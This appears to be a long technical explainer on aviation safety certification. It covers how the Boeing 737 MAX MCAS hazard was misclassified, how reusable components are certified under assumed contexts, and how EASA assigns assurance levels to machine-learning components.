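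An assurance case still depends on judgement. Littlewood and Strigini criticised developers for combining different kinds of evidence in informal and often unconvincing ways, and a well-organised document can contain a weak argument. Engineers may also build a careful argument for a level that is too low if the hazard assessment gave a failure condition the wrong class, as happened with the MCAS flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

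## What happens when the hazard assessment is wrong?

If engineers give a failure condition too low a severity class, they can follow every later step correctly and still build an unsafe aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case. Boeing classed the unwanted activation of one flight control function as major, two classes below catastrophic. The function later pushed two aircraft into dives within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

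### What MCAS did

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original version of MCAS. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down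 again.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. Eventually the crew no longer fully reversed each movement, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

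A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After several activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had also helped by warning the captain that the aircraft was diving, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation.

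On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. This crew also used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data suggest that someone had turned the switches back on by about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground with 157 people on board.

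### How Boeing classified an unwanted activation

Boeing did a preliminary FHA of MCAS in late 2012, using pilots in a motion simulator. KNKT describes the two major failure conditions in the table below. The other two come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

| Failure condition | Class |
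|---|---|
| MCAS does not work | Minor |
| MCAS activates unprompted and moves the stabilizer as far as it can, in normal flight | Major |
| MCAS activates unprompted for the equivalent of three seconds, in normal flight | Major |
| MCAS fails in the "operational flight envelope", which includes steep, tightening turns | Hazardous |

The hazardous failure condition had less influence on the design than its class suggests. The condition could occur at most once in ten million flight hours, but Boeing assumed only a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the part of its flight envelope where this condition applied. That allowed the system itself to fail once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷), which is looser than the usual limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition. The JATR objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for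 this calculation.

The major classification depended on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by trimming.
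- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, but Boeing's tests of them were weak. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, without reproducing the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The pilots felt the control column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but they had no other problems to deal with.

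On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the left and right instruments show different speeds and altitudes. The crews were already dealing with these warnings when MCAS first activated. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once might affect the pilots' response.

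### How real crews responded

According to the JATR, Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer only about one degree in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome.

The four-second figure came from FAA instructions telling test pilots how long to wait before correcting a failure. Test pilots know which failure is coming and how to respond. The JATR found no studies to support the figure, and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

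KNKT found that the Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation. This did not stop the stabilizer, which kept moving for ten seconds before the captain used the trim switches. At the second activation, the captain took eight seconds to use them. KNKT notes that the pilots were reacting to a heavy control column, not to MCAS, and that nothing in the cockpit directly linked what they felt to the right procedure.

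Investigators disagree about the second crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian final report gives the most probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false sensor reading. The report lists the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of the report. It believes an object, probably a bird, knocked off the sensor's vane. It also disputes the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked documentation about MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to all operators four months before the crash.

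The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played a greater role than the design.

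This dispute matters for deciding who was responsible, but it does little to show that the hazard assessment was right. If the Ethiopian crew handled the trim badly, they did what Boeing's assessment had assumed a trained crew would not do. The NTSB found that pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match the assessment's assumptions.

### How MCAS grew during development

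Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds only, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement per activation. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed. In March 2016, it extended MCAS to low speeds with a limit of 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and left the high-speed limit almost unchanged.

The new limit made the assumption about pilots much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS takes about two seconds to move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, so under the old limit it would have stopped before a pilot who took four seconds to respond had done anything. Moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, the new limit, takes more than nine seconds. The first activations on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

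Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change. KNKT quotes a Boeing requirements document stating that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator and that its class stayed the same. By this account, the pilots rated a full activation at low speed as minor, so the high-speed case still determined the class. But later in the same report, KNKT contradicts this, stating that the simulator tests covered only the 0.6-degree limit and never the 2.5-degree one.

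The JATR examined the formal safety assessment, which Boeing had last updated for revision C of the MCAS requirements. That revision covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C, so the document meant to justify the certified design described an earlier one. This finding doesn't settle the contradiction in KNKT's report, because pilots may still have tried the new version in a simulator without anyone updating the assessment.

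Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They decided that this was no worse than a single activation because they assumed the pilots would trim the aircraft after each one. The same assumption had justified the original hazard class.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. It received the FHA summary and the preliminary safety assessment too late to influence the design, and descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents. It had also delegated approval of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The JATR believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

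### Why one sensor was enough on paper

MCAS did not compare the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had added it to the existing speed trim system, which had only one channel. The rules did not require more than one, because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic failure conditions.

Because the hazard was classed as major, Boeing also did not have to draw a fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation or carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part failed, according to KNKT. Either analysis should have shown that a single false sensor reading was enough to activate MCAS.

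Boeing did analyse sensor failures at the level of the whole aircraft, but only for the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not raise its class, and Boeing did not update the analysis. MCAS had made the milder case of one false reading much more dangerous, but nobody had analysed that case separately.

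The rules for modified aircraft contributed to the gap. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, so it had to assess the parts it changed and anything those changes affected. The sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover the sensors' effect on MCAS. The JATR recommended that the rules also cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones.

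### What the lower class permitted

Each class brings its own requirements for the design below it. For a function with no independent backup, the differences are large:

| Requirement | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per flight hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| May one failure cause it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fault tree, and failure modes and effects analysis | Not required | Required | Required |
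| Development assurance level | C | B | A |

If Boeing had classed unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor would have broken the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The engineers would have needed a second source of information or a tighter limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. They would then have assigned levels within the new architecture, starting from level A. Boeing instead classed it as major, which allowed the single sensor and required only level C for that failure condition. The software may still have needed a higher level, because MCAS also had a hazardous failure condition and shared the flight control computer with other functions.

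In the terms used for assigning levels, Boeing's assessment treated the pilots as a backup. It assumed that the aircraft would be lost only if MCAS behaved incorrectly and the crew also failed to correct it. A backup counts in this way only if it is independent, but here one false sensor reading both activated MCAS and triggered misleading warnings to the pilots. An engineer would not have counted two computers that shared a sensor in this way as independent.

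### Would level A have prevented the accidents?

A higher development assurance level would not necessarily have prevented the MCAS activations. Investigators traced them to false sensor readings, not to a programming mistake. When the angle of attack appeared too high, the software moved the stabilizer, as its requirements specified. The software would have passed even if a level A team had tested every condition in the code against those requirements.

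The repairs support this. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2022) lists safety issues including the use of a single sensor, MCAS's repeated commands, and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. All three concern what Boeing required the software to do. Boeing changed those requirements so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can overcome with the control column.

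The best argument for level A is that it applies to requirements as well as code. Independent reviewers might have asked what MCAS would do with a false reading, or where the four-second figure came from, but they would have had trouble finding the answers at Boeing. The JATR reports that Boeing recorded its assumptions in separate "coordination sheets" instead of its requirements database, with no obvious way to check that they still held as the design changed. Boeing stated in its plan that its process met the objectives of ARP4754A, but the JATR found many cases where it did not.

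Better validation could have helped, but only if it had challenged the functional hazard assessment itself. Reviewers who accepted that pilots would correct any unwanted movement within four seconds had no strong reason to reject a design that relied on a single sensor. Raising the development assurance level while still classifying the hazard as major would have meant more checking of the same design. Classifying the hazard as catastrophic would have ruled that design out, however carefully Boeing had developed the software.

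### What regulators changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB wanted manufacturers that rely on pilots to respond quickly to a failure to consider every warning that might accompany it. It also wanted the FAA to develop better tools for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to require their use.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. In section 115, it instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of certain technical details, failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to those failures. The FAA did this in its 2024 guidance on system safety, which replaced a 1988 version and is still voluntary.

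The regulation itself changed in the same month, August 2024, but it was based mostly on recommendations an advisory group gave the FAA in 2001. The JATR complained that the delay let manufacturers keep using "geriatric guidance". According to NIST, the European authorities had adopted the recommendations in October 2003, almost 21 years before the FAA did.

Documenting a response time makes it easier to challenge. An FAA engineer who reads "four seconds" in a safety assessment can ask for the evidence, which is difficult if the figure appears only in a manufacturer's internal papers. But a well-documented assumption can still be false. The JATR wanted manufacturers to validate the response time for each failure in realistic conditions, with all the accompanying warnings.

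The JATR also proposed that the FAA re-examine every major hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This test takes little effort, and it would have flagged MCAS, because the aircraft crashes if MCAS keeps activating and the pilots do nothing effective. Pilots do correct many failures, so a hazard flagged this way doesn't necessarily belong in the catastrophic class, but the test shows engineers which classifications most need evidence about pilots.

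### Is the FHA the wrong tool?

Nancy Leveson of MIT and others argue that the deeper problem is a method that starts from failures. In the accidents that Wilkinson, Leveson and colleagues reviewed, the parts involved often worked as designed, which supports this argument. Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which MIT researchers tried on the wheel brakes.

In STPA, analysts first draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the aircraft and what information each controller receives. For every command, they then ask when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these dangerous things, including false information.

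Analysts applying this method to MCAS might note that a nose-down command is dangerous when the angle of attack is normal, and that MCAS could give that command if its sensor reads too high. The pilots are controllers too, so the analysts would also ask why a trained pilot might not reverse the movement. One answer is that the same sensor has set off several other warnings, a connection that Boeing's simulator tests left out.

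The right questions are easier to find after two accidents, though. Boeing's FHA had listed unwanted activation but given it the wrong class. An STPA team that believed pilots would respond within four seconds could have written down the same scenario and decided that the pilots would handle it. STPA's advantage is that it makes analysts ask why pilots might respond badly, whereas the FHA let Boeing take a good response for granted.

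The argument for keeping the FHA is that Boeing did not use it properly. The JATR had the impression that Boeing used its FHA reports to record a design it had already chosen, rather than to shape it. The JATR recommended a new FHA for every new function, starting from the whole aircraft. The NTSB asked for better evidence about pilots but did not ask for a different method, and the FAA kept the FHA in its 2024 guidance.

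Nobody had identified the accident scenarios during testing and certification, and the JATR took this as a sign that the existing methods needed to get better at finding interactions between systems. It also warned that tools designed for complicated machines may not be enough once the crew is counted as part of the system. The 737 MAX is a good reason to add something like STPA to the FHA, particularly where a hazard's class depends on what pilots will do. It is weaker evidence for replacing the FHA, because Boeing trusted an assumption it had tested under unrealistically easy conditions, and a team using either method could make that mistake.

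## Can a component be developed before its system is known?

A supplier can develop a component before its system is known if it assumes a function, a severity class and an environment, develops the component to the assurance level these imply, and records the assumptions so that the installer can compare them with the real aircraft. The level is still derived from the aircraft down to the component, but the aircraft is hypothetical until there is a customer.

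Suppliers have good commercial reasons to develop a component before its system is known. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Software Reuse*, most aviation software projects derive from existing systems. A company that has written an operating system for one aircraft would like to sell it for the next without repeating all the work.

### How a supplier works from assumptions

Before 2004, suppliers had no procedure for reusing accepted evidence directly in another company's project. They could resubmit everything and repeat the work, or trace the evidence back through the earlier approval and argue that it still applied. The FAA circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004) created one for software such as operating systems, libraries and communication protocols. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although it was written for DO-178B.

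The supplier's certification plan has to define the component's failure conditions, levels, limitations and intended use. For every DO-178B objective at the chosen level, the supplier also states how much credit it claims, what it assumes, what evidence it has and what the installer still has to do. The supplier can't claim full credit for an objective if the installer has to do anything more to meet it, even if the supplier has described the remaining work exactly.

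Some evidence doesn't depend on the aircraft. A supplier can review its source code against a coding standard once, and the result holds wherever customers use the same code. But it usually can't finish analyzing timing and memory use, which depend on the customer's processor and the other programs running on it. It probably also can't judge whether its derived requirements are safe. For example, a supplier that added the half-second filter described earlier to its wheel-speed program would not know how a future customer's brakes would use the reading.

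The FAA accepts a reusable component only as part of a real project. It writes an acceptance letter after it has certified an aircraft or authorised equipment that contains the component. The letter emphasises that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, and each later installer has to confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold.

### The automotive version

The car industry has set out this logic most clearly, in its functional safety standard ISO 26262, which calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier creates "justified assumptions" to replace the missing information about the system. The standard's guidance part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has worked examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component. Automotive levels run from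 A to D, and D is the strictest, whereas aviation's strictest level is A.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, separates two kinds of assumption. "Assumed safety requirements" describe what the component will do, such as reporting wheel speed to within 2%. "Assumptions of use" describe what the customer must do, such as supplying a steady voltage. The supplier lists both in a safety manual, and the customer has to check them against the vehicle. If they don't match, the customer must add safety measures or choose another component.

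Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, write these assumptions as contracts. A component guarantees behaviour G if its surroundings satisfy assumptions A. Some guarantees need extra conditions:

- If A holds, then G holds.
- If A and B both hold, then H also holds.

For example, the supplier of a lifting arm's controller might guarantee that it will stop the arm on any machine when a sensor fails, but guarantee accurate positioning only for arms of a certain length. If an assumption is false, the guarantee that depends on it may still hold, but the customer can't infer that from the supplier's evidence and would need new evidence.

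A contract can also omit an assumption. Šljivo and colleagues describe a component whose guaranteed response time depends on how the customer configures the compiler, but its contract doesn't mention this. An installer could check every listed assumption and still not get the guaranteed response time.

### Three outcomes at installation

Suppose a supplier sells a program that calculates wheel speed from sensor pulses. The supplier assumes that the brakes will use the result to prevent skidding, that the worst failure condition is hazardous, and that nothing independent backs the program up. It therefore develops the program to level B. It also states the maximum speed and the processor for which it has tested the program.

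| What the installer finds | Example | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same function and environment, level B or lower | Anti-skid brakes whose worst failure condition is major | It carries over |
| Same function and environment, level A | Anti-skid brakes whose worst failure condition is catastrophic | It still counts, but the installer needs more |
| Different function or environment | A system that uses wheel speed to detect landing | It may not apply, whatever the level |

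In the first case, the installer still has to review the program's known problems and test it on the aircraft's own equipment. The program may also contain functions that this aircraft doesn't need. ZVEI says such code must be removed in aviation, but the FAA lets it stay if the supplier and installer identify it and deal with the risk of it running by accident.

In the second case, someone has to do the extra work that level A requires beyond level B, mostly more independent checking and more demanding tests. This is manageable if the supplier has kept its requirements, code and test records. Starting from level D would be much harder, because level D has far fewer objectives. The installer could instead add an independent source of wheel speed, also at level B, if the two together satisfy Option 2. The complete function would still need level A development and integration.

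The third case is the most dangerous because the component can work perfectly. On a very wet runway, a tyre can ride on a film of water without spinning. The program would correctly report almost no wheel speed, but a system that relied on wheel speed to detect landing could fail to detect that the aircraft had landed, and might then block the spoilers and thrust reversers. Developing the program to level A would give more confidence that it reports wheel speed correctly, but would not fix the mistake of treating wheel speed as proof of landing.

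The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, was not suited to the new rocket's flight path. Ariane 4's engineers had left one number conversion unprotected because the value could not grow too large on that rocket's path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the number overflowed. The main and backup units ran the same software, so both failed within a minute of lift-off. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation that supports government space programmes, reports that mission failures are "often attributed to erroneous assumptions" about whether older hardware and software suit a new mission.

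A component can sometimes be reused despite a mismatch. Embitel, an automotive engineering company, lists three responses: accept a difference that doesn't threaten safety, change the vehicle's design, or change the component. Šljivo and colleagues add a "wrapper", which converts signals into a compatible format. A wrapper could convert kilometres per hour to knots, but it could not make wheel speed a reliable sign that an aircraft has landed.

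### What aviation standards say about reuse

ARP4754A has a section on reusing certificated systems and items, according to the contents list in *ARP-4754A ==> Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems (2010)*. ARP4754B covers reuse in its section on modifications instead. DMD Solutions explains that engineers now analyse the impact of a change and put each part into one of four categories: unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, or new. The category determines which development assurance activities they must carry out.

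The "affected" category covers parts that may need new work even though nobody has altered them. Engineers still have to notice that a part is affected. On the 737 MAX, the angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged, but a false reading from one of them had become far more dangerous.

*Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* (Berthon, Mutuel and Marchand, 2020) concludes that ARP4754A does not give enough guidance on commercial parts that weren't designed for aircraft. The makers of these parts usually keep their development records private, so an aircraft company can't review them.

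The FAA can also authorise a piece of equipment before anyone chooses an aircraft for it, under equipment standards called technical standard orders. Installing the equipment needs separate approval.

### Why missing records are hard to replace

A company may want to use software that works well but has no written requirements or reviews. DO-178B lets engineers reconstruct missing records by reverse engineering, for example by reading the source code and writing down the requirements it appears to meet. This risks copying the code's mistakes into the requirements.

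If the check on the right wheels were accidentally reversed in the earlier program that raises the wing panels, an engineer working backwards from the code could record the reversed check as intended. Even the level A tests would then pass, because the testers would be comparing the code with a record that contains the same mistake.

Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016), in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, therefore want experts who know what the product should do to judge the reconstructed requirements. In their survey, only about 60% of developers had access to such experts during reverse engineering. Among regulators and others who approve software, 18% said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering, though developers reported that fewer than 5% of their projects were initially rejected.

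Reverse engineering can succeed at level A, the highest level. Verocel, the company where Romanski and Daniels worked, reconstructed the evidence for an open-source library that supports programs written in Ada, and the FAA approved the library for use up to level A on the Boeing 787. But Romanski and colleagues took their data from Verocel's approved projects, so the data can't show how often reverse engineering fails.

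Another possible substitute is service history, a record of how the software has performed in use. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, explain that DO-178B accepts it as an alternative way to meet some objectives. The applicant has to show, among other things, that users reported problems reliably, that the software was stable and that the earlier environment was relevant. Ferrell and Ferrell call the use of service history in practice "extremely problematic". A committee working on air traffic systems could not agree on a minimum length of service.

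The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends one million operating hours and at least two years' experience for the two highest railway safety levels, as quoted in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015). By the formula used earlier for failure-free testing, a million hours without failure would support a failure rate of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 99% confidence. That is within aviation's limit for a major failure condition but 46 times the limit for a hazardous one.

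The hours also have to come from similar use. A million hours of preventing skids would be good evidence that the wheel-speed program works in brakes, but almost none that it can detect a landing.

Adding a backup or monitor can reduce the need for the missing development records, but it doesn't remove that need if the component contributes to a catastrophic failure condition. Such a component needs at least level C even with an independent backup, so it would be unacceptable with no development evidence. A monitor designed for the component's old function may also miss problems in the new one.

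### Why not build everything to level A?

If suppliers developed every component to level A, no customer could need a higher level. This would remove the second outcome, but it would be expensive. DDC-I's *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) puts the typical cost of level A software at tens of millions of dollars per component. It also estimates that reuse can cut the cost of recertifying derivative systems by 50–70%. DDC-I sells a reusable operating system, so both figures help it market its product. Whatever the exact cost, a company making a program for seat-back screens would have to meet every level A objective, even though the rules don't require it to meet any.

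ZVEI recommends considering one high level for all the software on a single computer when a large share of it is safety-related, because designers can then avoid the complexity of separating programs with different levels. But it warns that developers have to do more work, that mistakes can still spread between programs, and that software from other companies becomes harder to include.

The third outcome would remain even with an unlimited budget, because the supplier would still test the software against requirements written for an assumed use.

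A supplier can't complete level A development alone, because some objectives require a real system. It can sell a component with part of the level A evidence, plus a list of the work left for the customer.

Safety documentation written for automotive chips provides only part of the evidence needed to use them in aircraft. Schwierz and Forsberg (2018), in *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics*, examined the safety manuals of three chips aimed at the highest automotive level. An aircraft company has to show that the chip performs as its maker describes and that, as used, it meets the equipment's requirements. The manuals help with parts of both tasks, such as choosing which functions to use and handling known faults.

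Automotive ratings don't replace the aviation work. In an earlier comparison, Schwierz and Forsberg found that ISO 26262 did not reach the same design integrity as DO-254, partly because it doesn't require developers to trace requirements down to the detailed design. For the most critical uses, EASA's guidance also calls for protection outside the chip, such as a backup of a different type. How much the automotive rating helps depends on where the company installs the chip.

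### When assumed-context development works

The method works best when a component has a short list of foreseeable functions. An aircraft operating system, for example, allocates processor time and memory to programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. An installer can check whether those few services meet a particular aircraft's needs, so the supplier doesn't have to anticipate every aircraft. The method is much harder to apply to a product with open-ended uses, such as a general-purpose AI model.

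The supplier also has to state limits that someone can test. An installer can compare "accurate to within 2% up to 200 knots, on this processor, with a new reading every 10 milliseconds" with a real design, but "suitable for braking systems" gives them little to check. The supplier should also state what it hasn't examined, since an installer may otherwise take the lack of a warning as permission.

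Finally, someone must have the duty to make the comparison and the authority to reject the component. In aviation, the company applying for approval must make the comparison, and the FAA can withhold approval. In the car industry, the duty rests more on contracts and liability law because, according to ZVEI, ISO 26262 is not itself legally required for vehicle approval. ZVEI also warns that customers can easily overlook the work needed to integrate a ready-made component.

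Suppliers of reusable software still have duties after it is installed. The FAA requires them to keep a list of their customers and set up a way to share reports of problems in service. If the FAA orders a correction to one system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere. A fault found on one aircraft can therefore prompt checks on others, even if their manufacturers have never dealt with each other.

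## How are levels set for machine learning in aircraft?

A machine-learning component gets its level in the same way as any other part of an aircraft. Engineers list the ways its function could fail, classify the effects and assign the component a level. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA keeps these steps and refers applicants to ARP4754B and ARP4761 for allocating levels. The difficulty comes later, when the developer has to meet the requirements for that level.

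In machine learning, engineers choose a type of model, often a neural network, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples. The engineers don't write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. DO-178C relies on people being able to trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but a trained network's code does little more than multiply and add, and its behaviour comes from the weights.

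### Why code coverage misses a network's mistakes

Suppose a network with a single unit should compute max(0, 2*x* − 3*y* + 1), but training went wrong and set the weight on *y* to +3 instead of −3.

| Test | *x* | *y* | Correct output | Output with the wrong weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The program's only decision is whether the sum is above zero. Tests 1 and 2 run every statement and produce both outcomes of that decision, which is enough for the structural coverage that level A requires. The faulty network passes both tests. Only test 3 exposes the wrong weight, and a coverage tool would not show that test 3 was missing.

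An engineer could compare each weight in a one-unit network with a written requirement, but nobody can do this for a network with a million weights, because no requirement specifies the value of each one. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down, and that this behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

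### What learning assurance adds

EASA extends development assurance to the data and the training, and calls this "learning assurance". The developer writes requirements for both the component and the data, then divides the data into three separate sets, two for use during training and one held back for testing the result. The developer must show that the trained model performs well enough on new data (generalisation) and still works in adverse conditions (robustness).

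Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because steps such as rounding the weights can change its behaviour. The software that runs the model still goes through ordinary development assurance.

As with DO-178C, the level determines which objectives apply and how strictly. For each objective at each level, EASA either requires the developer to meet it with independence, requires the developer to meet it, or leaves the choice to the developer. Many objectives, such as defining the intended conditions of use, apply at every level. Others appear to become optional at level D, including giving a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new data, analysing the stability of the learning algorithm, and building in a check that inputs stay within the intended range.

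EASA also grades AI systems from 1 to 3 by how much authority they have, and this grade also affects which objectives apply. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it can act while a person oversees it, and at level 3 it has full authority. The grade is largely independent of the assurance level, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a system that only highlights information for a pilot gets the lowest authority grade, but it could still be safety-critical if the pilot acts on false information.

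DO-178C warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level. But when the safety assessment of a learned component needs numbers, EASA wants performance measurements that give a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. EASA admits in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

### The operational design domain

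The operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. A test score means little unless the conditions in which it was obtained are stated, and the ODD is used to specify those conditions. EASA derives the ODD from the broader "operational domain" of the whole system and adds the detail that people need to collect suitable training data.

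Consider a hypothetical network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. Its ODD might include:

- paved runways with standard markings
- daylight, with visibility of at least 5 km
- descent angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees
- distances of up to 3 km from the runway

The limits can depend on each other. For instance, the developer might accept a low sun behind the runway only when visibility exceeds 10 km.

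Developers use the operational design domain (ODD) to decide which images to collect, and testers use it to decide which cases to cover. If the training set contains no wet runways, engineers can see the gap and fill it. EASA calls uncertainty from this kind of missing knowledge epistemic. Noise from the camera's sensor causes aleatory, or random, uncertainty, which more data will not remove. EASA wants developers to keep random uncertainty as low as practicable and assess its effects on the whole system.

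The aircraft also has to detect when it has left the ODD. This is easy for the descent angle, which is one number with two limits, but much harder for the image. Snow on the runway changes thousands of pixels, and no simple limit on any of them separates snow from strong sunlight. EASA suggests a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data, but that detector can also be wrong. If conditions fall outside what the whole system was designed for, EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the flight safe without the function.

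The ODD only partly replaces traceability. In a traditional program, an engineer can explain a wrong output by finding the line responsible. With a network, the engineer may learn only that the output was wrong even though the input was within the stated conditions. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the next edition of the concept paper, EASA now calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability, which seems fair.

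### Which levels regulators accept

EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer, only for items at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, the highest level allowed is D. The model must also be "frozen", so it cannot keep learning in service. EASA says it set these limits because operating experience is limited and there are no accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at high levels.

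None of the main documents was a finished rule in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Learning covered | Highest item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024; not binding | Supervised and unsupervised, frozen | C (supervised), D (unsupervised) |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025; consultation over | Supervised and unsupervised | Limited at first |
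| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, frozen | C |

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step from guidance towards regulation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. It does not seem to have appeared by July, when the newest entry on EASA's consultation list concerned aerodromes. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as excluding adaptive or continuous learning from safety-related systems at first.

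ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, is meant to be the machine learning counterpart of the existing industry standards. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019. In slides from August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026 and limited the first issue to supervised learning at level C or below. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a publication target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, planned for June 2027.

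EASA has meanwhile moved ahead of the standard. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and systems with full authority. Comments closed on 12 August.

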